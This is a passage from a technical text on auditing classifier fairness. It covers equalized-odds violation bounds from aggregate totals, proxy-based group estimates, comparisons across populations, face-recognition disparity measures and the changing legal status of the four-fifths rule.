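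Sabato and Yom-Tov dropped eight classifiers because they labelled more than twice or less than half as many people positive as the incidence rates implied. Among the other ten, the smallest possible DCP was 12% of the cancer's prevalence for breast cancer and 35% for stomach cancer. So for every 100 people with stomach cancer, at least 35 people in the population deviate from the common baseline.

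The trade-off curves show that if the thyroid cancer classifier has a DCP of at most 18%, its error is at least 35%, and that if the skin cancer classifier has an error of at most 35%, its DCP is at least 28%. When unfairness is weighted three times as heavily as error, the lowest possible weighted sum of the two is 0.23 for breast cancer and 0.42 for stomach cancer. Sabato and Yom-Tov concluded that the lung cancer classifier was the most promising for a further study.

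These figures are less certain than the word "minimum" suggests. The method needs true and predicted totals for the same people, but here the incidence rates and state weights cover all residents and the predictions cover only Bing users. If people with stomach cancer are more likely to use Bing in some states than in others, the mismatch will look like unfairness. Chance variation in small states can also raise the bound when a disease is rare. The curves are a reasonable way to discard poor classifiers before an expensive study, but they do not prove that the remaining ones treat states unequally.

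Another experiment treated ten polls from the 2016 US presidential election as classifiers that predicted who would vote for the Democratic candidate. Two polls dated 6 November had curves that crossed. One allowed a lower error, but only with a DCP above 5%, while the other could have a DCP below 5%. The comparison concerns hypothetical classifiers with the same state totals as the polls, because a poll does not assign a vote to each resident.

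### Why two groups usually defeat the method

A straight line passes through any two points with different true shares, so with only two groups, the totals are consistent with equal error rates unless the line requires a rate below 0% or above 100%. Sabato and Yom-Tov demonstrate this problem with the Adult and COMPAS classifiers whose true DCP appeared earlier.

| Classifier | Protected attribute | True DCP | Bound from totals |
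|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 5.10% | 0.52% |
| Adult | Race | 4.79% | 0.27% |
| Adult, reweighted | Sex | 7.49% | 2.07% |
| Adult, reweighted | Race | 6.00% | 0.52% |
| COMPAS | Race | 10.44% | 3.34% |
| COMPAS, reweighted | Race | 10.91% | 3.59% |

The Adult data have five racial groups, but two of them contain more than 95% of the people, so the other three add little.

The first row can be checked by hand. Among women, 10.88% are high earners and the classifier predicts 8.45%. Among men, the figures are 29.98% and 27.21%. The line through these two points gives a false positive rate of about −2%, which is impossible, so the classifier cannot be perfectly fair, but it could be nearly fair. If it makes no false positives among men, it must find 91% of the high earners among them. The same rates among women would give a predicted share of 9.9%, and about 1.6% of women have to deviate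 to bring this down to 8.45%. Women make up a third of the data, so the DCP is 0.52%.

That hypothetical classifier misclassifies only 2.7% of people, compared with 16.2% for the real one. Both are consistent with the totals because the real classifier's many false positives and false negatives mostly cancel. There is also no trade-off curve in this case, since the same solution minimises both DCP and error. This often happens when the classifier predicts too few positives in every group, or too many in every group.

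COMPAS has a larger bound because its line is further out of range. The predicted shares for the two racial groups differ by 23 points and the true shares by only 17, so for both groups to have the same error rates, the true positive rate would have to exceed the false positive rate by about 140 points, and the maximum possible is 100.

Two groups with the same base rate are an exception. If their predicted shares differ, one point is directly above the other, and no such line can pass through both. Both groups in the running example have a base rate of 10%, so different predicted shares prove a violation.

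| Classifier | Predicted positive in A | Predicted positive in B | Bound from totals | True DCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 13.4% | 0.72% | 0.73% |
| 2 | 26.0% | 31.4% | 1.08% | 1.35% |
| 3 | 13.4% | 9.8% | 0.72% | 2.94% |

The bound is almost exact for Classifier 1 but is only a quarter of the actual violation for Classifier 3. Classifier 3 actually produces too many false positives in A, but its totals would be the same if it had a false positive rate of 3.8% in both groups, found every truly positive person in A, and missed 36% of those in B. Only 72 people would then deviate, instead of 294. The totals also don't show whether the people harmed are truly negative people in A or truly positive people in B.

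A bound near zero therefore means only that a nearly fair classifier could have produced these totals. It is not evidence that this one is fair, and a company should not present it as a pass. The most useful additional number an outsider can ask for is each group's false negative rate. Together with the totals, it determines the group's false positive rate, so anyone can calculate the exact DCP.

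Bar-Ilan University's *Making AI Fair* suggests using the method to check, without seeing individual decisions, whether a lender disadvantages single-parent families. With only two groups, single-parent families and everyone else, the method will often find little. Dividing each group by region would provide more points, but the resulting DCP would also include differences between regions. In addition, nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the lender can only estimate the share of good borrowers among all applicants.

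### Several labels

Each group has more unknowns when there are more than two labels. Its confusion matrix has k(k − 1) free entries for k labels, and the totals fix only k − 1 combinations of them, which leaves one unknown per group with two labels, 16 with five and 81 with ten. Sabato and colleagues can then only bound the smallest consistent DCP from above and below, as when the confusion matrices are known.

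The lower bound compares only how often the classifier gets each true label right, without distinguishing between kinds of mistake. This reduces the calculation to the two-label form. The upper bound again uses sequential linear programming, but now adjusts every group's confusion matrix as well as the baseline. With 50 states and ten labels, the program has 5,600 variables.

A high lower bound proves a violation. The upper bound limits how large a DCP the totals can prove, so if it is 1%, nobody can use those totals to show a DCP above 1%. A high upper bound does not prove a violation, because the search may have missed a solution with a lower DCP.

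Here are the ceilings that Sabato and colleagues calculated for their classifiers of US births, with the earlier ranges for the true DCP in brackets:

| Protected attribute | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendant at the birth | 0.75% (1.91–2.08%) | 0.74% (1.80–1.82%) | 0.15% (1.03–1.04%) |
| Father's race | 0.26% (0.92–1.28%) | 0.32% (1.17–1.18%) | 0.24% (0.67%) |
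| Mother's race | 0.12% (0.65–1.12%) | 0.14% (0.61–0.62%) | 0.10% (0.58%) |
| Who pays | 0.05% (1.74–1.89%) | 0.59% (1.73–1.75%) | 0.13% (1.21%) |

For the tree and the attribute "who pays", the totals could reveal at most 3% of the true violation. The ceiling is higher for the Census classifiers, probably because there are many more states than types of payer. It is 46% of the lower estimate of the true DCP for the median tree and 52% for the median neural network. In this setting, the paper's tables give the ceilings but not the lower bounds, so they do not show how much unfairness an outsider could have proved.

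In an experiment with British elections from 1918 to 2019, Sabato and colleagues imagined a classifier that predicts everyone will vote as they did last time, with regions as the groups. If votes shifted differently across regions, this classifier should have a high DCP. The calculated values range from 1.32% for 1970 to 8.57% for 1923. These are also upper bounds, so they suggest which elections deserve a closer look but do not establish that votes shifted differently across regions.

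### When nobody recorded the groups

An auditor may instead have every individual prediction and true label but no record of each person's race or other protected attribute. The usual remedy is a proxy, an estimate of the person's group based on other information. In the United States, a common proxy for race combines a person's surname with where they live.

When the proxy assigns people to the wrong group, it mixes the groups' error rates. Classifier 1 has a false positive rate of 2% in A and 6% in B. Suppose the proxy places a random 10% of each group in the other. The truly negative people it places in B are then 1,620 from B and 720 from A, and their false positive rate is 4.8%. The rate among those it places in A is 2.1%, so the apparent gap is 2.7 points instead of 4.

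*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) derives a general bound on this error. In the simplest case, with two groups and two labels, the bound is proportional to the true disparity and to the proxy's error rates. The paper advises trusting a direct proxy estimate only when the proxy is accurate and the true disparity is small. The second condition is hard to use because the disparity is what the auditor is trying to measure. A small disparity also limits only the absolute error. In the example, the proxy understates the gap by a third whether the gap is four points or 40.

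If the proxy's mistakes are random and their rate is known, an auditor can correct for the dilution. Here, dividing the apparent gap by 0.67 restores the original four points. But the mistakes are often not random. A lender's classifier and the proxy may both rely on postcodes. Members of B who live in mostly-B areas would then be more likely both to be recognised as B and to get a false positive, which could make the apparent gap too large.

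A more cautious approach is to calculate the largest true disparity consistent with the data, whichever people the proxy misplaced. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2022) gives simple formulas for the worst-case gaps in true and false positive rates, under assumptions that its experiments satisfied. The same reasoning applies to Classifier 1, where the auditor knows how many truly negative people the proxy misplaces in each direction but not which ones, so any of them might be false positives.

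| Share of each group misplaced | Apparent gap (B minus A) | Possible true gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 points | −1.0 to +5.3 points |
| 10% | 2.7 points | −3.5 to +14.0 points |

Even a proxy that assigns 99% of people to the correct group does not establish which group has the higher false positive rate. The range is wide because false positives are rare here. When a group has only about 108 of them, moving 72 misplaced people from one group to the other can change its rate substantially.

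The paper also considers how to correct a classifier when only the proxy is available. Equalising error rates across the proxy groups generally does not give the smallest worst-case violation, even with a very accurate proxy. This is so whenever the proxy's two kinds of mistake are even slightly unbalanced. The paper's correction instead minimises the worst-case violation directly, and it lost little accuracy in the experiments. However, a classifier with a smaller worst-case violation than another can still have a larger true violation, and the auditor cannot tell when this happens.

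Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, extend worst-case bounds to risk scores. Multiaccuracy requires a score's average error to be close to zero in each of many groups, which may overlap. Multicalibration, a stricter version of calibration within groups, requires this among people in each group who have similar scores. Neither condition implies equalized odds.

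A group's violation is measured by adding up its members' errors, keeping their signs, and dividing by the size of the whole population. A score between 0 and 1 differs from the true label by at most one, so each person the proxy misplaces can change the sum by at most one. The true violation is therefore no larger than the proxy group's violation plus the share of people the proxy misplaces. If these are 1% and 5%, the true violation is at most 6%. Bharti and colleagues also show that adjusting a model to satisfy the conditions for proxy groups can substantially reduce the worst-case violation for the real ones. The bound is less useful for small groups. A limit of 6% adds no information about a group that makes up 5% of the population, because its violation can't exceed 5% anyway.

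An auditor can often narrow these ranges by asking a random sample of people which group they belong to. The sample shows how often the proxy is wrong and whether its mistakes are more common among people the classifier also gets wrong. It needs enough of the classifier's false positives and false negatives to be informative, so when these errors are rare, it helps to sample misclassified people more heavily and weight the results to correct for this.

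## Comparing classifiers and populations

A regulator may want to compare two classifiers, or the same classifier in two states. The comparison is useful only if the numbers differ because of the classifiers or the states, and not because of how somebody measured them. Even on a single population, the choice of measure can change the ranking. These are the results for the running example:

| Classifier | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B | Gap | Ratio | DCP |
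|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 | 0.73% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | **6 points** | 1.3 | 1.35% |
| 3 | 6% | 2% | 4 points | 3.0 | **2.94%** |

Classifier 2 is the worst by the gap, Classifiers 1 and 3 by the ratio, and Classifier 3 by DCP. Classifier 3 has the worst DCP because its gap, though smaller than Classifier 2's, affects the larger group, which has four times as many truly negative people. Classifier 2 has the lowest ratio because it makes many false positives in both groups.

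Comparing the error rates directly resolves part of the disagreement. Classifiers 1 and 3 have lower false positive rates than Classifier 2 in both groups, and all three have the same false negative rates. Replacing Classifier 2 with either of the others would reduce errors in both groups, so its low ratio is no reason to keep it. Classifier 1 makes 252 false positives, 108 of them in group B, while Classifier 3 makes 468, 36 of them in B. The choice between these two depends on whether a lower total matters more than protecting the smaller group.

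### When only the population changes

Suppose groups A and B had 5,000 members each and every classifier kept its error rates. The DCP of Classifier 1 would rise from 0.73% to 1.84%, because truly negative people in B would make up 45% of the population instead of 18%. The DCP of Classifier 2 would rise to 3.38% and that of Classifier 3 would fall to 1.84%, so Classifier 2 would become the worst by DCP. Classifier 2's DCP overtakes Classifier 3's when B reaches about 35% of the population.

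Base rates also matter. The table shows Classifier 1 on four populations, with its error rates held fixed. The last two populations keep the original group sizes.

| Population | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in selection rates | Gap in positive predictive values | DCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 points | 3.6 points | 21.9 points | 0.73% |
| Equal group sizes | 4 points | 3.6 points | 21.9 points | 1.84% |
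| Base rate of 20% in B | 4 points | 11.0 points | 4.7 points | 0.65% |
| Base rate of 50% in both groups | 4 points | 2.0 points | 4.5 points | 0.41% |

When the base rate in group B doubles, the classifier treats people with the same true label exactly as before, but the gap in selection rates triples, the gap in predictive values shrinks by more than three quarters, and DCP falls slightly.

DCP is a count of people, so it should change when the number of people affected changes. But a company could then lower its DCP by expanding into places where few members of B live. To compare classifiers tested in different places, an auditor can recalculate each DCP from the local error rates, using one agreed set of group sizes and base rates. Statisticians similarly apply one standard age distribution when they compare death rates between countries. The original DCP still shows how many people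 are affected in each place.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, state that a classifier's error rates are the same in two populations when the characteristics it uses have the same distribution in both among people with the same group and true label. In their example, a hospital trains a model on data from 2019, and by 2023 the disease has become more common in one group. If the characteristics have the same distribution as before among sick people in each group, and also among healthy people in each group, every true and false positive rate stays the same. Equalized odds then still holds if it held in 2019.

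A change in base rates can change selection rates even if error rates stay the same, because selection rates depend on both. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can have equal selection rates before and after a change in base rates only if the change happens to have the same effect on both groups. Multiplying both base rates by the same factor does not generally keep selection rates equal, although one remark in their paper suggests that it does. If the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 70 points in both groups, doubling base rates of 10% and 30% raises the selection rates by 7 and 21 points.

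The condition does not always hold. If the disease seems more common only because doctors have started to diagnose milder cases, the sick people of 2023 will resemble healthy people more closely than those of 2019 did, and the model will probably miss a larger share of them.

In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) give the gap a second meaning that helps with comparisons. If error rates within groups stay fixed, the overall rate changes linearly with the group shares, and the gap is the slope. Under Classifier 1, the overall false positive rate is 2.8% when B makes up 20% of truly negative people, 4% when it makes up half, and 6% when it makes up all of them. A company entering a new market can use this to predict how its overall error rate will change.

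Becker and colleagues recommend their standardised distance for comparing models, datasets and points in time. But this distance depends on the population's makeup, because it weights cut-offs by how common each score is. In the earlier example with two groups of equal size, the distance was 0.125. With no change to anyone's score, it would be 0.20 if group B made up 80% of the population and 0.05 if B made up 20%. The plain distance is 0.10 in all three cases.

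### Rare labels and unstable gaps

Estimates of gaps in error rates become erratic when one label is rare, even though the definition of these gaps does not involve base rates. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, generated every possible set of results for 56 people in two groups, more than 553 million sets. They calculated six measures for each set and examined how the values were distributed at different base rates and group shares.

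The distribution of the gap in true positive rates hardly depended on the group shares, except that the gap was more often undefined when one group was very small. It depended much more on the share of positives. With one truly positive person in each group, the gap can only be −100, 0 or 100 points, and half of the possible outcomes give zero. A gap of zero therefore becomes more likely as positives become rarer, even if the classifier is no fairer. Gaps in false positive rates behave the same way when negatives are rare.

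Brzezinski and colleagues then trained six types of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult income data, varying the share of high earners from 1% to 99%. Gaps in accuracy and in selection rates were the most stable. Gaps in true positive rates became unstable when high earners were rare, and gaps in predictive values were even less stable. Varying the share of women made little difference to any measure.

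These results reflect small numbers more than rarity. At a base rate of 1%, a sample of 1,100 contains 11 high earners, of whom about four are in the test data. No rate based on about two people per group can be stable, but a dataset of a million people with the same base rate would contain 10,000 high earners. An auditor should therefore look at the number of people with each true label, not only at their share.

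Stability isn't a good reason to switch to the gap in accuracy either. Suppose a disease affects 1% of each group, and a test finds every sick person in one group and none in the other. If the test is equally accurate for healthy people in both groups, the gap in accuracy is one percentage point, while the gap in true positive rates is 100 points.

### The same model in different states

Real populations differ in group shares, base rates and many other ways at once. *Retiring Adult* (2021) provides prediction tasks based on US census surveys from 2014 to 2018, covering all 50 states and Puerto Rico. In one experiment, a model was trained on one state's data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested in the other 49 states. Its accuracy and the racial gap in its selection rates varied substantially from state to state. An adjustment that equalised selection rates in the training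 state often failed to do so elsewhere.

Change over time had much less effect. A model trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap in selection rates stayed almost constant. Four years is a short period, however. The main results also concern selection rates, which change with base rates even when error rates stay the same, so they are weak evidence about how much violations of equalized odds vary between states. Group shares alone cannot explain the variation, since the gap between two groups doesn't depend on them.

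Part of any difference between states will be due to sampling. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) examines this by drawing repeated samples of 1,000 people, retraining the model on each sample in one test and keeping a single model fixed in another. It describes common fairness measures as fragile under such changes, which is plausible for error rates. If a sample contains 100 truly positive people from each group and the true positive rate is 80%, the margin of error on the gap between groups is about 11 points, so two states could differ by that much through chance alone.

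The definition of the label also affects the comparison. *Retiring Adult* reports true positive rates for similar models trained on data from 1994 and 2018:

| Year | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 points |
| 2018 | 66.5% | 51.7% | 14.8 points |

The gap grew, although the later model found a larger share of high earners in both groups. The two gaps also measure different things, because about 24% of people earned more than $50,000 in 1994, compared with roughly 37% in the 2018 data. Varying the cut-off for the 1994 data between $6,000 and $70,000 substantially changed both accuracy and the size of the violations.

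### One threshold, different error rates

A deeper objection is that a gap in error rates may reflect the population rather than the decision rule. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same threshold to everyone. For pretrial detention, the best threshold is the cost of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. A threshold of 25% means society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime.

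This rule generally produces unequal error rates. Suppose everyone's true risk is either 10% or 40%, the estimates are perfect, and the threshold is 25%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a 10% risk | 50% | 80% |
| Share of people with a 40% risk | 50% | 20% |
| Base rate | 25% | 16% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |

People with the same risk receive the same decision, yet the false positive rates differ by 26 points and the false negative rates by 30. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Testing for discrimination means checking whether people at the margin, close to the threshold, face the same standard, but error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold.

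Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalising error rates can hurt both groups. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. If 25% is the best threshold for everyone, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to use thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the wrong way round, as its own explanation of their effects shows.) White defendants with a risk of 20% would then go to jail even though detaining them does more harm than good. Black defendants with a risk of 28% would go free, and if their victims mostly live nearby, Black communities would suffer the harm.

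Worse predictions can also close the gap in false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually discarded information that distinguished low-risk from high-risk Black defendants. When the false positive rates became equal, the probability that the model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender had fallen from 76% to 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Corbett-Davies and Goel find that false positive rates are highly sensitive to base rates, which seems to conflict with Asiaee and Aryan's results. The results differ because Asiaee and Aryan apply an unchanged classifier to a new population, while Corbett-Davies and Goel assume that the risk estimates are accurate for each population. Under that assumption, a higher base rate raises everyone's estimate. If a group's base rate rises from 10% to 20%, a person's estimated risk of 15% rises to about 28%, which is over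 the threshold. A regulator comparing two states therefore needs to know whether the company adjusted its model for each.

### Replies to the objection

A gap can matter without being evidence of discrimination. In the example, innocent people in the first group are almost three times as likely to go to jail as innocent people in the second, and using a single threshold for both groups does not make this harmless. The objection does, however, rule out inferring from the gap alone that the rule is biased.

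A single threshold is also only as fair as the risk estimates it is applied to. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that if police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests can overstate Black defendants' risk of reoffending. They prefer to predict violent offences, where they expect this problem to be smaller.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's own example of a discriminatory bank shows another weakness. The bank estimates default risk from an applicant's postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated for every group, and it applies the same threshold to all of them, yet it rejects creditworthy Black applicants because they live in areas with high default rates. Comparing error rates among people who would repay can expose this harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel would also condemn the bank, because it ignores useful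 information, but an outsider often cannot know what information a lender could have used.

They also limit their case for a single threshold to situations where costs and benefits are about the same for everyone. If detention does more damage in one community than in another, different thresholds may be justified.

The objection has less force when an auditor compares classifiers on the same people, because differences between the results cannot come from the people. To compare across populations, the auditor can build a benchmark by fitting the best available risk model to each population, applying one threshold and calculating the gap. If the benchmark gap is 26 points and the classifier's is 27, the population probably explains most of the classifier's gap. If the classifier's gap is 40 points, the extra 14 points need another explanation. The benchmark inherits any bias in the labels,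 so a match does not rule out bias in the classifier.

### Levelling down

Every measure of degree reaches its best value when groups have equal error rates, whether the worse-off group improves or the better-off group deteriorates. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call the second outcome levelling down. They argue that many methods for making classifiers fairer work this way, and that researchers rarely report or justify the harm. Here are two ways to repair Classifier 1:

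| Version of Classifier 1 | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B | Gap | DCP | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 0.73% | 252 |
| Levelled down | 6% | 6% | 0 | 0 | 540 |
| Levelled up | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 180 |

Levelling down adds 288 false positives in group A and helps nobody in group B, but it scores as well as levelling up on the gap, the ratio and DCP. This is another reason to publish each group's error rates beside the degree, before and after any repair.

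Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard of performance for every group and improving performance for groups that fall below it. This avoids rewarding harm that helps no one. But the standard needs to cover both false negatives and false positives, because reducing one can increase the other. For example, a hospital can raise a group's true positive rate by lowering the threshold for a diagnosis, but this sends more of the group's healthy members for unnecessary tests.

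Levelling down is sometimes defensible. When people compete for a fixed number of places, an undeserved advantage for one group leaves fewer places for another, so removing it helps those who lost out. Levelling down has no such benefit when a false positive in group A does not affect anyone in group B.

### Face recognition

Face recognition is a good test of these ideas because many algorithms can be compared on the same task and the same photographs. In one-to-one comparison, the software predicts whether two photographs show the same person. A false match is a prediction that photographs of two different people show the same person, and it can let a stranger unlock a phone. A false non-match is a prediction that two photographs of the same person show different people, and it can lock the owner out. If "same person" is the positive label, false matches are false positives and false non-matches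 are false negatives.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports NIST's tests of 189 algorithms. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. False match rates tended to be high for people from East Asia and from East and West Africa, and low for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, so the pattern depended at least partly on the algorithm.

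The objection from risk distributions is weaker here because a photograph usually contains enough information to identify the person, whereas no model can predict with certainty who will be arrested next year. *Retiring Adult* draws this contrast and cites IBM, which retrained a face analysis system on more diverse images and reported a tenfold fall in errors for darker-skinned women. Better data can push error rates towards zero in every group, so the rates can be equalised without raising any group's rate.

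False matches are so rare that gaps are of little use for summarising these differences. A later NIST report, Grother's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 8* (2022), considers ratios instead, including the highest group's rate divided by the lowest group's, and the highest divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The Gini index is another option. Sheng and colleagues define it for d groups with rates w as

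Gini = (sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all ordered pairs of groups)/(2d × sum of the rates).

Multiplying by d/(d − 1) makes its maximum 1 for any number of groups. Two invented algorithms with four groups show how these summaries can disagree:

| | Algorithm X | Algorithm Y |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per 100,000 comparisons | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 2, 2, 2, 10 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.009 points | 0.008 points |
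| Highest divided by lowest | 10 | 5 |
| Highest divided by geometric mean | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Gini index, adjusted | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Algorithm X has an unusually low false match rate for one group, and Algorithm Y has an unusually high rate for one group. Dividing by the lowest rate makes X look worse, because the divisor comes from a single well-served group. Dividing by the geometric mean makes Y look worse, as does the Gini index. If X produced no false matches for its best-served group, both ratios would be undefined, but its Gini index would rise only to 0.33.

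Howard and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, proposed three properties for a fairness measure. Differences in false match and false non-match rates should both contribute sensibly at realistic error rates, the measure should have clear limits, and it should remain calculable when a group has no errors. They found that existing measures did not have all three. Suppose two groups have false match rates of 0.001% and 0.01%, and false non-match rates of 1% and 2%. A measure that adds the gaps gets 99% of its value from the false non-matches. A measure that multiplies the ratios depends mostly on the false matches, whose ratio is 10, compared with 2 for the false non-matches.

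Their alternative, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE), is a weighted average of the adjusted Gini indices for the two error rates. In this example the indices are 0.82 and 0.33, so with equal weights GARBE is 0.58. GARBE puts both kinds of error on a common scale, and a user who cares more about false matches can give them more weight.

GARBE is still a relative measure, so an algorithm that is worse for everyone can score better on it. With equal weights, GARBE is 0.25 for Classifier 1 in the running example and about 0.07 for Classifier 2. Howard and colleagues suggest keeping every algorithm that no other beats on both accuracy and GARBE. Compared with Classifier 1, Classifier 2 would be kept because its GARBE is lower, even though its false positive rate is higher in both groups. Comparing error rates group by group would rule it out.

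The choice of photographs matters as much as the formula. Software confuses two people of the same sex, age and region more often than two people chosen at random, so a test with random pairs will give lower false match rates. Each algorithm also has an adjustable threshold, and a stricter one reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Figures for two algorithms are comparable only if the tester built the pairs in the same way and set the thresholds by the same rule. NIST's continuing tests meet both conditions. The disparities that Singal reported have persisted while the leading algorithms changed, so the rates for each group need checking even when an algorithm ranks high overall.

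### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Fix the groups, the true label, the meaning of "positive" and the rule for setting thresholds before looking at any results.
2. Test all the classifiers on the same people. If this is impossible, record how the populations differ in group shares, base rates and the way people entered the sample.
3. List both error rates for every group, with the number of people behind each.
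4. Set aside any classifier that another one matches or beats on every error rate in every group, provided that the differences are too large to be chance.
5. Choose a measure that fits the harm: a gap for the extra risk to each person, a ratio for relative risk when errors are rare, or DCP for the share of the population affected. Use the same formula for every classifier.
6. Calculate an interval for the difference between two classifiers' results by resampling the same people for both. Separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.
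7. Across populations, recalculate DCP with common group sizes and base rates, and compare each gap with the one that a single threshold on accurate risk estimates would produce.

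## Turning a degree into a decision

A comparison can show which classifier is less unfair, but somebody still has to decide whether the better one is good enough to use. That decision needs a threshold and a consequence for crossing it. The best-known threshold is the American four-fifths rule for hiring.

### The four-fifths rule

A California state panel framed the four-fifths rule in the early 1970s, and US federal agencies jointly adopted it in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces federal law against job discrimination. To apply the rule, an investigator calculates each group's selection rate, such as the share of its applicants whom the employer hires, and divides it by the highest group's rate. Under the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), a ratio below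 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group.

The agencies gave worked examples in the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). Here is one of them:

| Group | Hiring rate | Divided by the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black | 51% | 0.85 |
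| Hispanic | 48% | 0.80 |
| American Indian | 45% | 0.75 |

Only the American Indian rate is below the line. The employer has not necessarily broken the law, but it must now show that its selection procedure measures or predicts job performance, justify the procedure in some other way, or switch to one without the adverse impact. The agencies called four-fifths a rule of thumb, not a legal definition, and denied that it allows up to 20% discrimination.

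The agencies were also willing to depart from the four-fifths rule in both directions. Suppose a ban on applicants with an arrest record excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above four-fifths. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the ban excludes Hispanic people at two and a half times the rate and the sample is large. But suppose an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, below four-fifths, but hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would make the Black rate higher. The agencies would not act on so few people without other evidence.

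They preferred the ratio to a significance test because the test often misses even a large real difference when the sample is small. But the ratio is also unreliable in small samples. If two groups have the same true selection rate of 20% and 100 people apply from each, chance alone will put the ratio below 0.8 about 40% of the time. With 1,000 applicants from each, this falls to about 1%.

The strictness of the rule also depends on how many people the employer selects:

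| Highest selection rate | Lowest rate that passes | Gap allowed | Rejection rate, relative to the best-treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1 point | 1.01 times |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 72% | 18 points | 2.8 times |
| 96% | 76.8% | 19.2 points | 5.8 times |

Since the rule ignores true labels, it cannot test equalized odds. Its result for the running example depends on what a positive prediction means, even though the error rates are the same either way. If it means rejection, the three classifiers have ratios of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.96, and all pass. If it means a job offer, the ratios are 0.73, 0.83 and 0.73, and only Classifier 2 passes.

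### The rule in machine learning

Watkins, McKenna and Chen criticise the spread of the rule in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022). Disparate impact is the legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because it burdens one group more than another, even without proof of intent. The ratio is one piece of evidence at the start of such a case, meant to open an inquiry into the job and the alternatives. Watkins and colleagues object that researchers and software developers have detached the ratio from that inquiry and treated it as the legal definition, so that it alone decides the question.

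Besse and colleagues, for example, describe 0.8 as a legal score for deciding whether an algorithm's discrimination is acceptable, a reading the agencies had rejected in 1979. They then apply it to the Adult income data, where the share of women with high incomes is 0.36 times the share of men. A perfect classifier would reproduce that ratio and fail the 0.8 threshold. Because the data involve no hiring decisions, the failure reflects differences in earnings.

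The ratio in the data is a more useful benchmark here than 0.8. A logistic regression scored 0.25, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.30, so it predicted a wider difference between women and men than exists in the data. Besse and colleagues conclude the same about a random forest, which scored 0.32, but its interval runs from 0.27 to 0.37 and the evidence is much weaker.

### The rule's legal standing

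In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). In June 2026, government lawyers went further in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The lawyers acknowledged that the 1978 guidelines were still in effect but concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone and press employers to make decisions based on race.

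Other agencies followed. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, announced that it had removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases by early August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By late October the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The National Law Review noted that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Anyone who relies on the rule should therefore check its status first.

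Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rescinding the guidelines would not repeal it. A claim would still have three steps. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, the employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), a legal analysis in the Daily Report, therefore advises employers to keep monitoring.

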